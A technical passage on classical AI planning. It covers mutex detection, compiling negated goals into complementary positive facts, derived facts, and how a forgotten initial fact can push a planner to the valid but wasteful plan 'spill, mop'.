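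The simplest test would call a pair of facts a mutex if they aren't both true at the start and every action that adds one deletes the other. This test is safe but too weak. It misses {holding A, holding B}, because pick-up(A) doesn't mention B. The hand can't hold both blocks because pick-up(A) requires the hand to be empty, which is impossible while it holds B.

Bonet and Geffner therefore test a whole list of pairs together. A pair {p, q} may stay on the list if

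- p and q are not both true in the initial state;
- every action that adds p either deletes q, or doesn't add q and has a precondition r such that {r, q} is also on the list;
- the same holds with p and q swapped.

The procedure starts with a list of candidate pairs and keeps removing those that fail until none do. For example, {holding A, holding B} stays because pick-up(A) and unstack(A, B) both require "hand empty", and {hand empty, holding B} is on the list. {hand empty, holding B} stays partly because put-down(A) requires "holding A", and {holding A, holding B} is on the list.

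This reasoning is sound, although it looks circular. Suppose a plan made some pair on the final list true, and consider the first time that happened. The action responsible added one fact and left the other in place, so one of its preconditions formed a listed pair with that other fact. That pair was already true one step earlier, which contradicts the assumption that this was the first time.

With two blocks and A starting on B, the nine facts form 36 pairs. The procedure immediately removes the six pairs in which both facts are true at the start. It removes {holding A, B clear} because unstack(A, B) adds both facts. It can then remove {A clear, B clear}, because put-down(A) adds "A clear" and its only precondition, "holding A", no longer forms a listed pair with "B clear". When the procedure stops, 16 pairs remain, and in this small case they are exactly the pairs of facts that can never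 be true together. They include {hand empty, holding A} and {hand empty, holding B}, so the planner has recovered the negation that the model left implicit.

Another common method gives every pair of facts an estimated cost. *Improving Heuristics Through Relaxed Search* (Haslum, 2011) describes a family of estimates called hᵐ, in which the estimated cost of a large set of subgoals is the highest estimated cost of any subset of at most m facts. For h², the planner computes a table of costs for single facts and pairs before the search starts. A pair that is true initially has a cost of zero. For any other pair, the planner considers each action that can come last, adds its cost to the estimated cost of the subgoal that remains, and takes the lowest total.

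To reach {holding A, holding B}, the last action must pick up one block while the hand holds the other, so the remaining subgoal contains "hand empty" and a held block. Reaching that subgoal requires putting down or stacking one block while still holding another, which again requires two held blocks. Each round adds to the cost without reaching the initial state, so the cost is infinite and the pair is a mutex. The table takes polynomial time to compute for a fixed m, but the time grows exponentially with m. Haslum says m is typically at most 2.

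Checking pairs of facts doesn't catch every impossible goal. UMBC's test problems include two such goals. One has A on B and B on A, which is a mutex, so a planner can reject it at once. The other is a ring of three blocks, with A on B, B on C and C on A. Sadeqi and colleagues use such a ring to show the limits of checking pairs, since any two of its facts can be true together. The planner can still reject this goal one step later, because whichever block it assumes went on last, the next subgoal has the hand holding that block while another block sits on it, which is a mutex. Other impossible sets of facts can take longer to detect. Practical methods also don't find every mutex pair because, as Bonet and Geffner note, that is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists.

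### What mutexes gain in backward search

HSPr prunes any subgoal that contains a known mutex. Bonet and Geffner compared it with HSP2, a forward planner that uses the same search algorithm and estimates costs in the same basic way. HSPr computes the costs of facts once, from the initial state, instead of recomputing them in every state as HSP2 does, so it is 6–7 times faster at generating subgoals. On a set of 15 package-delivery problems, HSPr took about a quarter of the time HSP2 did. But it solved only three of six Tower of Hanoi problems and one of three problems about changing a flat tire, while HSP2 solved them all.

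Bonet and Geffner suspected that undetected impossible subgoals were part of the trouble. To save time, HSPr had started with a limited list of candidate pairs, mainly those in which some action adds one fact and deletes the other, plus some related pairs. When they started with all pairs instead, HSPr solved all three tire problems. The larger list made no difference in most domains, and it made HSPr several times slower on package delivery, where it had many more pairs to check in every subgoal and gained nothing from them. Three tire problems are a small sample, and the experiment compares a shorter list of mutexes with a longer one, so it doesn't measure the full benefit of using mutexes.

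In the blocks world, HSPr did no better than HSP2. This is surprising because HSPr generated subgoals faster and had, on average, less than half as many options at each step. Bonet and Geffner's general explanation for such results is that forward search never produces impossible states and benefits from fresh cost estimates.

Partly for such reasons, researchers mostly gave up on backward search during the following decade. *Revisiting Regression in Planning*, a 2013 paper by Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues, recounts this history and tries to bring later advances in forward search to backward planners.

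A planner can also use mutexes earlier, before it generates an impossible subgoal. Put-down(B) requires the hand to hold B, so the hand can't also be holding A, and putting B down doesn't put A into it. "Holding A" must therefore be false afterward, even though the action doesn't list it as a delete effect. In a technique called e-deletion, the planner treats it as a delete effect anyway, and the ordinary regression rule then rejects put-down(B) as the last step toward {holding A, B clear}.

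The benefit can be large in symbolic search, which processes whole sets of states at once. Sadeqi and colleagues cite 2013 work by Torralba and Alcázar in which symbolic search performed about as well backward as forward when both directions used the mutexes found by h².

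## Replacing negative goals with positive facts

"Hand empty" is a positive fact that a modeller wrote by hand to stand for several negations. A program can also create such complementary facts automatically, one for each fact that some goal or precondition negates. A planner that accepts only positive conditions can then treat "not fire" as the ordinary goal not-fire. (The hyphen matters from here on: not-fire is a positive fact that a state can contain, while "not fire" is a negation.)

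### Why some planners accept only positive conditions

A negated condition is easy to check in a single state but harder to handle when a planner reasons about many states at once. For example, many planners estimate the distance to a goal by ignoring delete effects, so that facts only accumulate. Suppose there is a fire, water is at hand, and the goal is "not fire". Without its delete effect, extinguish does nothing, so the estimate is that no plan exists, although one action is enough. If the goal is instead the positive fact not-fire, which extinguish adds, the estimate is correctly one action.

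Other planners accept only positive conditions because their input format cannot express any other kind. In Graphplan, preconditions and goals are lists of facts. Gazen and Knoblock (1997), in *Combining the Expressivity of UCPOP with the Efficiency of Graphplan*, call this format awkward for most domains, but Graphplan was much faster than planners with richer languages.

Those richer languages already existed. Pednault had proposed one, ADL, in 1989 as a middle ground between STRIPS and a more general logic of action. When Drew McDermott released PDDL in 1998, its extensions to STRIPS included negated preconditions and effects that occur only under certain conditions. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) describes these extensions as essentially those of ADL. It also quotes McDermott's maxim for PDDL, "physics, not advice", and takes it to mean that a model should describe how the world works,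 not how to search for a plan. A modeller can therefore write `(not (fire))` as a goal without considering how the planner works internally. A planner that can't handle negation can reject the problem, or a preprocessor can translate it first.

### The translation step by step

Gazen and Knoblock built such a preprocessor for Graphplan. It accepted the input language of UCPOP, a planner that allowed negations, conditional effects, "or", "for all" and rules for deducing facts.

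The preprocessor starts by turning the goal into an action. For the goal "not fire", the new action has "not fire" as its precondition and adds a single fact, goal-achieved, which becomes the new goal. The preprocessor also replaces the initial state with one dummy fact and creates a first action that adds all the real ones. Everything complicated is now inside an action, so the later stages need only one set of rules. In particular, a negated goal has become a negated precondition. The two new actions add extra steps to the finished plan, which have to be removed.

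The preprocessor handles negations last, because its earlier stages create new ones. In one of Gazen and Knoblock's examples, moving a briefcase also moves the money if the money is inside. The preprocessor splits this action into two, one that requires the money to be in the briefcase and one that requires it not to be.

For every fact p that appears negated in some precondition, the last stage does the following:

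1. Create a new fact, not-p.
2. Replace each precondition "not p" with not-p.
3. If an action adds p, make it delete not-p as well.
4. If an action deletes p, make it add not-p as well.
5. Add not-p to the initial state if p isn't there.

Step 5 is easy to forget. If the initial state contains neither p nor not-p, a planner may have to make p true only to make it false again.

The two fire actions come out like this:

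| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| extinguish | fire, water | not-fire | fire |
| ignite | matches, not-fire | fire | not-fire |

Gazen and Knoblock's example has three places (a bank, a home and an office) and one action, go(x, y), for going from x to y. The agent starts at the office. Gazen and Knoblock assume that "not at" appears in some precondition, as it would if, for instance, the goal were "not at office".

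| | Original | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | at office | at office, not-at home, not-at bank |
| go(x, y) requires | at x | at x |
| go(x, y) adds | at y | at y, not-at x |
| go(x, y) deletes | at x | at x, not-at y |

Going home and then to the bank produces these states:

| Step | State |
|---|---|
| Start | at office, not-at home, not-at bank |
| After go(office, home) | not-at office, at home, not-at bank |
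| After go(home, bank) | not-at office, not-at home, at bank |

Every state contains exactly one fact from each pair, and the first trip already achieves not-at office. The number of "at" facts has doubled from three to six. This growth can be more of a nuisance for relations between objects. With 100 objects, a relation such as "next to" has 100² = 10,000 instances, nearly all false at the start, so the initial state would gain almost 10,000 facts. Gazen and Knoblock don't consider this a problem in practice, because relations usually involve few objects at a time.

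### The test on 41 problems

Gazen and Knoblock tested their preprocessor on the 41 problems, from 18 domains, that came with UCPOP. Graphplan solved every translated problem in under 15 seconds, including translation time. UCPOP failed on seven, reaching its search limit after roughly 400 to 1,000 seconds. UCPOP was faster on 13 problems, all of them trivial ones that took less than a second. On one Tower of Hanoi problem, UCPOP took 80 seconds, while the preprocessor and Graphplan together took 0.13 seconds.

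This is mostly a comparison of two planners, so it doesn't separate out the time spent replacing negations. That can't have taken long, though, since the whole translation took 0.03 seconds or less on 37 of the 41 problems. The two slowest translations took about 9.3 seconds each because of conditional effects. One action for pushing a box had 36 of them, and splitting the action in two for each effect would have produced 2³⁶ actions, or about 69 billion. The preprocessor avoided this by working out in advance the conditions that no action can change.

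The method needs a complete list of objects from the start, so it couldn't translate domains at all if their actions created new objects, as some actions did in an office domain.

### Going home from home

The definition of go(x, y) doesn't require x and y to be different, so go(home, home) is a legal action when the agent is at home. It both deletes and adds "at home". In PDDL, as Fox and Long define it, deletes come before adds, so the agent is still at home afterwards, as it should be.

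The translated action both adds and deletes "at home" and "not-at home". Since adds again take precedence over deletes, both facts are true afterward. If the goal is "not at home", a planner can now return the one-step plan go(home, home), which makes "not-at home" true even though the agent hasn't moved.

The mistake is to translate the two effects separately when one of them overrides the other. The correct rule first cancels any delete that the same action's add overrides, and then translates what is left:

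add′(a) = add(a) ∪ {not-p : p ∈ del(a) − add(a)}

del′(a) = (del(a) − add(a)) ∪ {not-p : p ∈ add(a)}

Here p ranges over the facts that have a complement. For go(home, home), the rule removes the delete of "at home". The translated action then adds "at home" and deletes "not-at home", so it changes nothing, just like the original. The program has to apply this rule after filling in actual places for x and y, because the effects of go(x, y) conflict only when x and y are the same place.

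A modeller could also add a precondition that x and y differ. This solves the problem by removing go(home, home) from the model, which is harmless here because the action has no effect.

This rule is right only when deletes are applied before adds, as in PDDL. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, write the state update with the deletes last. They need complementary facts to handle soft goals, which earn a reward but are optional. At the end of a plan, their planner can collect a soft goal p at zero cost if p holds, or forgo it at a cost equal to the lost reward if not-p holds.

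If an action's deletes take effect after its adds, the original go(home, home) leaves the agent nowhere, and the naive translation leaves neither fact true. The correct rule is then reversed, so that the delete cancels the add. A third convention, from *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2000), makes any action with contradictory effects inapplicable.

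| Convention | Original go(home, home) | Naive translation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds win (PDDL) | at home | both at home and not-at home |
| Deletes win | not at home | neither at home nor not-at home |
| Contradictory effects forbidden | can't be applied | can't be applied |

Only under the third convention does the naive translation agree with the original model.

### What the translation does to plan length

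By the late 1990s, researchers generally agreed that negated preconditions added little to STRIPS and that conditional effects added a lot. Nebel wanted to make this precise. The usual measure of difficulty doesn't help, because deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for every language in the family that he studied, from basic STRIPS upward. (PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly only in an enormous amount of time.)

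Nebel compared planning languages by how concisely one can express the domains and plans of another. A translation between them must not enlarge the domain more than polynomially, and the way it translates actions must not depend on the particular initial state or goal. He then distinguished the languages by how much longer the plans become after translation.

Nebel proves that a program can translate negated preconditions and goals into basic STRIPS in polynomial time, and that a sequence of actions solves the original problem exactly when the corresponding sequence, which has the same number of actions, solves the translated one. If the original language has conditional effects and the translation keeps them, the translated plan needs one additional action at the end to check that no fact and its complement are both true.

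Removing the conditional effects themselves can require either many more actions or longer plans. Suppose there are two rows of n lamps, and the second row must be made to match the first. With conditional effects, one action can turn each lamp in the second row on if its partner is on and off if its partner is off. Without them, the task needs either a separate action for each of the 2ⁿ patterns or many steps to copy the lamps. Nebel uses an example of this kind to prove that no translation of reasonable size can avoid this trade-off.

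| Feature to remove | Necessary growth in plan length |
|---|---|
| Negated preconditions and goals | none |
| Conditional effects | more than linear, but polynomial is enough |
| Arbitrary logical formulas in preconditions | more than linear, but polynomial is enough |
| Arbitrary formulas together with incomplete knowledge of the state | more than polynomial, under a standard assumption in complexity theory |

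This also justifies the crude part of Gazen and Knoblock's preprocessor, which splits conditional effects. Splitting can produce exponentially many actions, but no method can do fundamentally better if plans may grow by no more than a constant.

Nebel's results are about the length of plans and the size of domains. They don't guarantee that a planner will be equally fast on both versions. Whether it is depends on how the planner represents facts internally.

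### Three options in Fast Downward

Fast Downward, one of the planners in the redundancy experiments, stores a state as a set of variables that may have more than two values. For example, the agent's position can be one variable, location, with the values bank, home and office. An action requires certain variable values and sets new ones. The language has no direct way to require that a variable *not* have a certain value.

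In an entry in the project's issue tracker, gabi (2010), in *Implement different ways to handle negative preconditions*, lists three ways around this. For an action that requires "not at office", they amount to the following:

| Option | What the planner gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Translate early, as the planner FF does | an extra fact, not-at office, which the actions keep up to date | might do worse on problems that already work well |
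| Derived variable | an extra variable, which a rule computes from location after each action | most of the planner's heuristics don't support such variables |
| Multiply out | two copies of the action, one for location = bank and one for location = home | the number of copies can grow exponentially |

The first option is Gazen and Knoblock's. The second might be best for a heuristic that handles derived variables properly, but gabi thinks it is probably the worst in general. The developers implemented the third, which was probably the easiest, though gabi would have liked all three, with a setting to choose between them.

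Multiplying out creates few copies of an action if there are few alternatives. With three places, "not at office" leaves two. But an action with five negated preconditions, each on a different variable with 11 values, would need 10⁵ = 100,000 copies. Gabi worried that such cases would come up in some of the stranger automatically generated problems. A negated goal needs a little more work, since "at the bank or at home" isn't a single value either. One way to handle it is to create a separate version of Gazen and Knoblock's goal action for each alternative.

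This problem doesn't arise if a variable has only two values. Suppose the variable fire is either yes or no. Extinguish requires fire = yes and sets fire = no, and ignite does the reverse. "Not fire" becomes fire = no, which is the only alternative, so each action needs only one copy. Every state contains exactly one of the two values, so step 5 is unnecessary.

Variables with more than two values also remove the conflict in go(home, home), because the action sets location to home, which it already was. The conflict arose only because the original model used a separate true-or-false fact for each place, so one trip had to change two facts. Using a separate two-valued variable for each place would bring the conflict back, since go(home, home) would have to set the variable for home to both no and yes.

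### Facts that follow from other facts

So far, every negated fact has been one that actions add or delete. PDDL also has derived facts, which no action changes directly. The planner computes them from the other facts with rules, also called axioms. A standard example is whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. Grundke and Röger (2025), in *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)*, use this rule:

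path(x, y) holds if there is an edge from x to y, or if there is an edge from x to some z and path(z, y) holds.

The planner starts by assuming that there are no paths, applies the rule everywhere it can, and repeats until nothing new appears. With edges from a to b, b to c and c to d, it goes like this:

| Round | New paths |
|---|---|
| 1 | a to b, b to c, c to d |
| 2 | a to c, b to d |
| 3 | a to d |

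That makes six paths among the 16 ordered pairs of points (counting pairs such as a to a), so "not path" is true of the other ten. If an action adds an edge from d back to a, every point can reach every point, including itself, and all ten negated facts become false. In a different network, the same action might change none of them. So one can't simply write "delete not-path" into the action's effects, as steps 3 and 4 of the translation would.

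Gazen and Knoblock translate each rule into a "deduce" action that the planner can use when it needs the derived fact. Any action that might affect the fact first deletes every instance of it. This works if the domain uses derived facts only positively, according to *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011), which documents the problems of the 2004 International Planning Competition. It fails with negated ones. In the blocks world version, for example, moving any block deletes "clear" for every block, and the negation stage then turns each delete into an added "not-clear". If the goal is that A not be clear, the planner can move some other block and stop, without ever deducing that A is still clear.

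The remedy is to make the deductions compulsory. In one translation for the competition, an action that affects the rules puts the planner into a special mode, where it must recompute the derived facts before doing anything else. These steps count as part of the plan, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of objects that a derived fact relates. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* cites experiments in which even completely naive direct support for derived facts let FF do much better in some domains than it did on translated problems.

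Even planners that support negation directly may handle it only roughly. When FF estimates distances, it treats every negated derived condition as true, as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) explains. So a goal such as "no path from a to d" adds nothing to the estimate, however hard it is to achieve.

Rules can also contain negated derived facts. For example, a network is acyclic if no point has a path to itself. The PDDL standard forbids this rule because "path" is derived and appears negated. Many researchers allow such rules if they are arranged in layers, so that the planner finishes computing "path" before it evaluates "acyclic". Grundke and Röger show that rules that follow the standard can express everything that layered rules can, and they give a translation that removes the negations.

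Their translation also creates a complementary fact for each derived one, but it defines the complement by rules instead of updating it through actions. Rules can only establish that a fact is derivable, not that it isn't, so Grundke and Röger compare the rounds in which facts first appear. They assign round f + 1 to every fact that never appears, where f is the last round that produces a new fact. In the network above, f is 3, so the path from a to d has round 3 and the missing path from d to a has round 4.

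They then define a relation between two facts, which holds if the first appears later than the second or never appears. No fact appears later than itself, so the relation holds between a fact and itself exactly when the fact never appears, which is what the complement should express. The hard part of the proof is showing that rules without negated derived facts can define this relation. "Acyclic" then needs only the positive condition that not-path holds between each point and itself. The same complement could replace a negated derived fact in a goal.

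Preprocessing can also introduce negations. Grundke and Röger give the example of a two-player game, where a position is winning if the player has a move after which every reply by the opponent leads to another winning position. This rule contains no negation, but Fast Downward rewrites "every reply leads to a winning position" as "no reply leads to a position that isn't winning", and adds a derived fact meaning "some reply leads to a position that isn't winning". Now "winning" depends on the new fact being false, and the new fact depends on "winning" being false, so neither can go in an earlier layer than the other. Listing the possible replies one by one would avoid this, but would make the problem description larger.

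### The same plans as before

A correct translation changes how a planner stores "not fire", but it doesn't change which plans are valid. For ordinary facts the proof is short. For any state s, let t(s) be the translated state, which contains everything in s plus not-p for each p that s lacks:

t(s) = s ∪ {not-p : p ∉ s}

By step 5, the translated problem starts in t(s₀), where s₀ is the original initial state. An agent can apply an action in s exactly when it can apply the translated action in t(s), since t(s) contains not-p exactly when p is false in s. If the action leads from s to s′, the translated action leads from t(s) to t(s′), because whenever its effects change p, they also change not-p to match. The same is true of every action in the plan, so the two versions go through corresponding states to the end, and the goal holds in one final state exactly when it holds in the other.

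So if lighting a fire and then putting it out was a valid plan before, it still is:

| Step | Original state | Translated state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {water, matches} | {water, matches, not-fire} |
| After ignite | {fire, water, matches} | {fire, water, matches} |
| After extinguish | {water, matches} | {water, matches, not-fire} |

The empty plan also remains valid, and still costs nothing. Working backward from the translated goal gives the familiar sequence of subgoals:

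{not-fire} → {fire, water} → {water, matches, not-fire}

The last set still contains the first, so a planner that discards supersets of earlier subgoals stops here. The same is true with a two-valued variable, where fire = no replaces not-fire and fire = yes replaces fire. Naming the complementary fact "safe" makes no difference either, because a planner with the goal "safe" only has to make it true at the end.

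The translation can change the search even if it doesn't change the set of valid plans. A backward planner can immediately reject a subgoal that contains both "fire" and "not fire" because the two contradict each other. After the translation, fire and not-fire are separate positive facts, so the planner has to work out that they are a mutex. The procedure from the blocks world finds this pair, since each fire action that adds one of the two facts deletes the other. A two-valued variable makes this step unnecessary because it can't hold both values at once.

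Distance estimates can also differ between the versions, as they did for the burning fire at the start. A satisficing planner may therefore return a detour for one version and a direct plan for the other. An optimal planner finds the same lowest cost for both. Making the detour invalid requires a condition on the intermediate states. A preprocessor can translate that condition too, but adding it changes the problem.

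## Clean and dirty: a missing fact that forces the detour

Gazen and Knoblock's preprocessor adds the complementary facts that the initial state needs, but a modeller who writes a pair of opposites by hand, such as clean and dirty, has to remember to add them. If the initial state lists neither, the only way to reach "clean" may be to make something dirty and then clean it.

Here is a made-up example with one floor and two actions:

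```
(:action spill
  :effect (and (dirty floor) (not (clean floor))))

(:action mop
  :precondition (dirty floor)
  :effect (and (clean floor) (not (dirty floor))))

(:init)
(:goal (clean floor))
```

The modeller forgot to put anything about the floor in the initial state. Under the closed-world assumption, "clean" and "dirty" are therefore both false rather than unknown, which is impossible for a real floor.

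A person can notice the problem from the words "clean" and "dirty", but a planner can't. According to Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a predicate's meaning and its relationship to other predicates depend only on the effects of actions and the facts in the initial state. Renaming the predicates to q7 and q12 wouldn't change the planner's task.

Working backward from the goal takes two steps:

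R({clean}, mop) = {dirty}

R({dirty}, spill) = {}

Every state satisfies the empty subgoal, so the search ends there. Run forward, the plan goes like this:

| Step | State |
|---|---|
| Start | {} |
| After spill | {dirty} |
| After mop | {clean} |

No plan shorter than "spill, mop" works. "Clean" is false at the start, so the empty plan fails. Mop can't run first, and spill alone leaves the floor dirty. Every valid plan must include a spill at some point before a mop, so an optimal planner returns "spill, mop" whenever both actions have positive costs.

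The safeguards from the coffee example don't help here. The goal doesn't hold in the initial state, and the empty subgoal isn't a superset of {clean}. Action Elimination keeps both actions, because without the spill the mop action can't be applied and "clean" never becomes true. Cutting the plan at the first state where the goal holds removes nothing, because that is the last state.

A plan validator also accepts the plan. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for a planning course, describes two programs from the validation system VAL. Parser checks that a file follows the PDDL standard, and Validate checks that a plan is valid for a given domain and problem. The floor task passes both checks because neither program compares the initial state with an actual floor.

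### When the same mistake leaves no plan

Whether the missing fact leads to a detour or to no plan at all depends on the spill action:

| Spill action | Result when the initial state lists neither fact |
|---|---|
| requires nothing | spill, mop |
| requires "not dirty" | spill, mop |
| requires "clean" | no plan |
| absent from the model | no plan |

Requiring "clean" stops the agent from spilling anything on a floor that is neither clean nor dirty, though the requirement seems reasonable, since only a clean floor can become dirty. The same thing happens in the fire example after translation. If the initial state contains neither fire nor not-fire, the agent can't extinguish anything, and it can't ignite anything either, because ignite requires not-fire.

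In the blocks world, forgetting to list "hand empty" has an even more obvious result. If no block is listed as held either, no action can run.

A modeller who gets no plan will probably look for a mistake. But if the spill action is unrestricted, the planner quickly returns a valid plan, and a program that executes plans automatically may simply run it.

### Why search guidance leads to the spill

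A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every valid plan. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes how LAMA, one of the satisficing planners from the redundancy experiments, finds landmarks and uses them to guide a forward search.

Every fact in the goal is a landmark, because it must be true when the plan ends. LAMA works backward from these facts. For each landmark that is false at the start, it collects the actions that could be the first to make it true. If they all share a precondition, that precondition is also a landmark. In the floor task, only mop adds "clean", and mop requires "dirty", so "dirty" is a landmark. Only spill adds "dirty", and spill has no preconditions, so the process stops.

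This is similar to regression, except that LAMA keeps only what all the possible actions have in common. If the model also had an action that replaced the floor with a clean one and had no preconditions, "dirty" would no longer be a landmark. (The shortest plan would then be to replace the floor, which is hardly an improvement.)

LAMA estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks that a plan still has to reach, including any that it has reached but needs again. It also uses a variant of FF's estimate, which ignores delete effects. If every action counts as one step, the two estimates agree on the floor task:

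| State | Landmarks still to reach | Estimate without delete effects |
|---|---|---|
| Start | dirty, clean (2) | 2 |
| After spill | clean (1) | 1 |
| After mop | none (0) | 0 |

Making the floor dirty therefore counts as progress. LAMA also marks spill as a preferred action, because spilling reaches a landmark in one step. LAMA puts states reached by preferred actions into extra queues. Whenever the search finds a state with a better estimate than any before, LAMA raises the priority of those queues by 1,000, so it takes roughly the next 1,000 states from them.

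A heuristic has little to guide when there are only two actions, so suppose there are ten rooms and the agent can spill or mop in any of them. All ten must be clean at the end, but the modeller listed only nine as clean in the initial state and forgot the kitchen. The landmark count starts at 2, because the kitchen must become dirty and then clean. Spilling in the kitchen lowers the count to 1, while spilling in any other room raises it to 3, because that room must then be cleaned again. A search guided by the count therefore favors spilling in the kitchen.

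Raising the cost of spilling doesn't help, because every valid plan contains a spill, and it even makes the spill look like greater progress. LAMA's landmark estimate adds the number of remaining landmarks to the lowest cost of first reaching each one. If spill costs 100 and mop costs 1, the estimate for the single floor falls from 101 + 2 = 103 at the start to 1 + 1 = 2 after the spill.

The estimates are correct for the task the modeller wrote, because in that task the agent is closer to its goal once the floor is dirty.

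### Four repairs

The modeller can add the missing fact, write the goal as a negation, use a single two-valued variable, or have a program check the initial state before planning. The right plan depends on the actual floor, which the faulty file doesn't describe:

| Repair | If the floor is really clean | If the floor is really dirty |
|---|---|---|
| none | spill, mop | spill, mop |
| add the missing fact | do nothing | mop |
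| goal `(not (dirty floor))`, initial state unchanged | do nothing | do nothing |
| one two-valued variable | do nothing | mop |
| check that exactly one fact holds | no plan until someone fixes the file | no plan until someone fixes the file |

Adding the missing fact is the most direct repair, and it also changes the landmarks. If "clean" is true at the start, LAMA does not work backward from it, so "dirty" is no longer a landmark. If "dirty" is true at the start, it is still a landmark, but the agent has already reached it.

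Listing `(not (dirty floor))` in the initial state doesn't supply the missing fact, because "dirty" was already false. In Fast Downward's issue tracker, malte (2011) points out that PDDL allows such entries and that they are redundant unless they clash with a positive fact. The initial state still doesn't contain "clean", so the plan is still "spill, mop".

Using `(not (dirty floor))` as the goal rules out the detour, because the goal holds at the start and the planner can stop immediately. But if the floor is really dirty and the modeller forgot to say so, the planner treats it as not dirty and returns the empty plan. The floor then stays dirty, whereas the detour would have ended with it mopped. Defining "clean" by a rule, as the absence of "dirty", has the same advantage and the same risk.

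A two-valued variable prevents the mistake, because in the format Richter and Westphal define, the initial state must give every variable a value.

But the modeller has to choose this representation, because automatic conversion doesn't reliably produce it. LAMA's translator looks for groups of mutually exclusive facts and replaces each group with one variable, which records which of the facts is true, if any. For clean and dirty, that variable would need a third value for "neither", and the faulty task would start with that value. If the translator doesn't find the group, it keeps two separate true-or-false variables, both false at the start, so the mistake remains in either case.

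Mutexes miss it for the same reason. The procedure from the blocks world establishes that "clean" and "dirty" are never both true, but the missing condition is that at least one of them is always true.

### Checking the initial state

PDDL has no standard place to state that exactly one of two facts must hold at the start. Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024), in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains*, propose adding rules that determine which initial states are legal. Their rules for the blocks world include several pairs of this kind. For example, an initial state is illegal if some block is neither on the table nor on another block, and also if some block is both. The equivalent rules for floors would be:

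- The initial state is illegal if some floor is neither clean nor dirty.
- The initial state is illegal if some floor is both clean and dirty.

Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026), in *Verifinsta*, turned this idea into a tool that uses a planner to check the rules. The tool keeps the initial state, removes all actions and makes "legal" the goal. With no actions, only the empty plan can succeed, so the new task has a solution exactly when the initial state is legal. The faulty floor task would fail this test because the planner could no longer spill anything to get out of the impossible state.

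Grundke and colleagues ran the tool on 1,688 problems from nine domains of a 2023 planning competition. It classified 1,560 as legal and 13 as illegal, and ran out of time or memory on the other 115. One of the 13 comes from Floortile, a domain in which robots paint a grid of tiles, and lists a tile as clear although a robot is standing on it. This is the reverse of the mistake in the floor example, because two incompatible facts are present instead of both missing. All 13 problems are very small, and Grundke and colleagues think people wrote them at least partly by hand.

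The rules can also contain mistakes. The tool initially rejected 127 of the 188 problems in a domain about making sandwiches for children, mostly because its rules about the number of portions differed from those of the program that generated the problems. After Grundke and colleagues changed the rules to match, it rejected only seven. A rule for one pair of opposites is much simpler, but someone still has to know that the two facts are opposites and write the rule.

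Another kind of check looks for properties that hold in every reachable state. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) suggests comparing the properties a program finds with those an expert expects. In a planetary rover domain, a rover's store should always be either full or empty, but the program doesn't find this property because the action that empties the store is modelled incorrectly. A modeller who expected "exactly one of clean and dirty" could likewise notice that it was missing, although the fault in the floor task is in the initial state, not in an action.

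### How often this happens

There seems to be no documented case in planning forums, course material, domain-checking tools or game AI of a planner making something dirty because the initial state listed it as neither clean nor dirty. But missing initial facts are a familiar problem, and Linköping University lists them among the things to check when a planner can't find a solution. In a mailing-list exchange with Minh (2008), Silvia Richter reported that an example blocks world problem lacked the line setting the total cost to zero.

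A planner can also mishandle omitted facts even when the problem file is correct. Li (2015) reported that the planner JavaGP found no plan for some problems until the initial state listed the negation of every goal that wasn't yet true. Under the closed-world assumption, those extra entries shouldn't matter.

The mistakes people report tend to prevent a planner from finding a plan, perhaps partly because those are easier to notice. For example, the organizers of the 2014 International Planning Competition removed 18 unsolvable problems from two domains after people found bugs in the programs that generated the problems. A forced detour would be harder to spot in a long plan, especially if spilling and mopping were both normal parts of the job.

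Repair tools often depend on the same signal. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (2025) describes a 2010 method by Göbelbecker and colleagues that changes the initial state to make an unsolvable task solvable. If the floor task had no spill action, the method could repair it by adding either "clean" or "dirty", but there is nothing to repair when "spill, mop" already works. The same is true for an AI agent in *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), which is instructed to add initial facts whose absence prevents the planner from finding a solution.

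Other methods in the survey let the modeller supply a plan that should *not* be valid. If the modeller supplied "spill, mop", such a tool would change the actions' preconditions or effects, which are already correct. It might make spill require "clean", which would leave the faulty task with no plan.

General error checkers also miss errors. *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes* (Sleath and Bercher, 2023) lists potential errors in planning domains. According to notes on the paper by sino-huang (2023), Sleath and Bercher also published 56 flawed test domains, and none of the well-known tools they tried found every error.

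A newer version of the course page from Linköping University recommends testing actions with very small problems, much as programmers test individual functions. On the floor task, a test that checks only whether a plan exists would pass, so to catch the detour the modeller would also have to write down the expected plan. For a floor that is already clean, that plan is to do nothing, and "spill, mop" would fail.

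## The door that may be locked: making a condition true to be sure it is false

The floor was neither clean nor dirty only because someone left a line out of a file. Sometimes, though, nobody knows whether a condition holds. Suppose a robot has to make sure that a door is unlocked, has no way of telling whether it is locked now, and has two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
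| lock | none | locked | nothing |
| unlock | locked | nothing | locked |

The robot can lock the door at any time, which changes nothing if the door is already locked, but it can unlock only a locked door. The goal is "not locked". A plan has to work in both of the worlds the robot might be in:

| Plan | If the door starts locked | If the door starts unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | ends locked | ends unlocked |
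| unlock | ends unlocked | fails, because unlock can't run |
| lock | ends locked | ends locked |
| lock, unlock | ends unlocked | ends unlocked |

The plan "lock, unlock" succeeds whether the door starts locked or unlocked. Any other plan that succeeds in both cases must also begin with lock, because the robot can't use unlock while the door might be unlocked, and must end with unlock, because lock leaves the door locked. If both actions have positive costs, an optimal planner therefore returns "lock, unlock". If the door started unlocked, this is a make-then-undo plan.

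### Why the plan survives truncation and pruning

A planner with full knowledge can cut any plan for "not p" at the first state where p is false. Here, that state comes before the first action if the door starts unlocked and after the second if it starts locked. The robot doesn't know which case it is in, so it can't choose between the two cuts. The door is unlocked in both cases only at the end of the plan.

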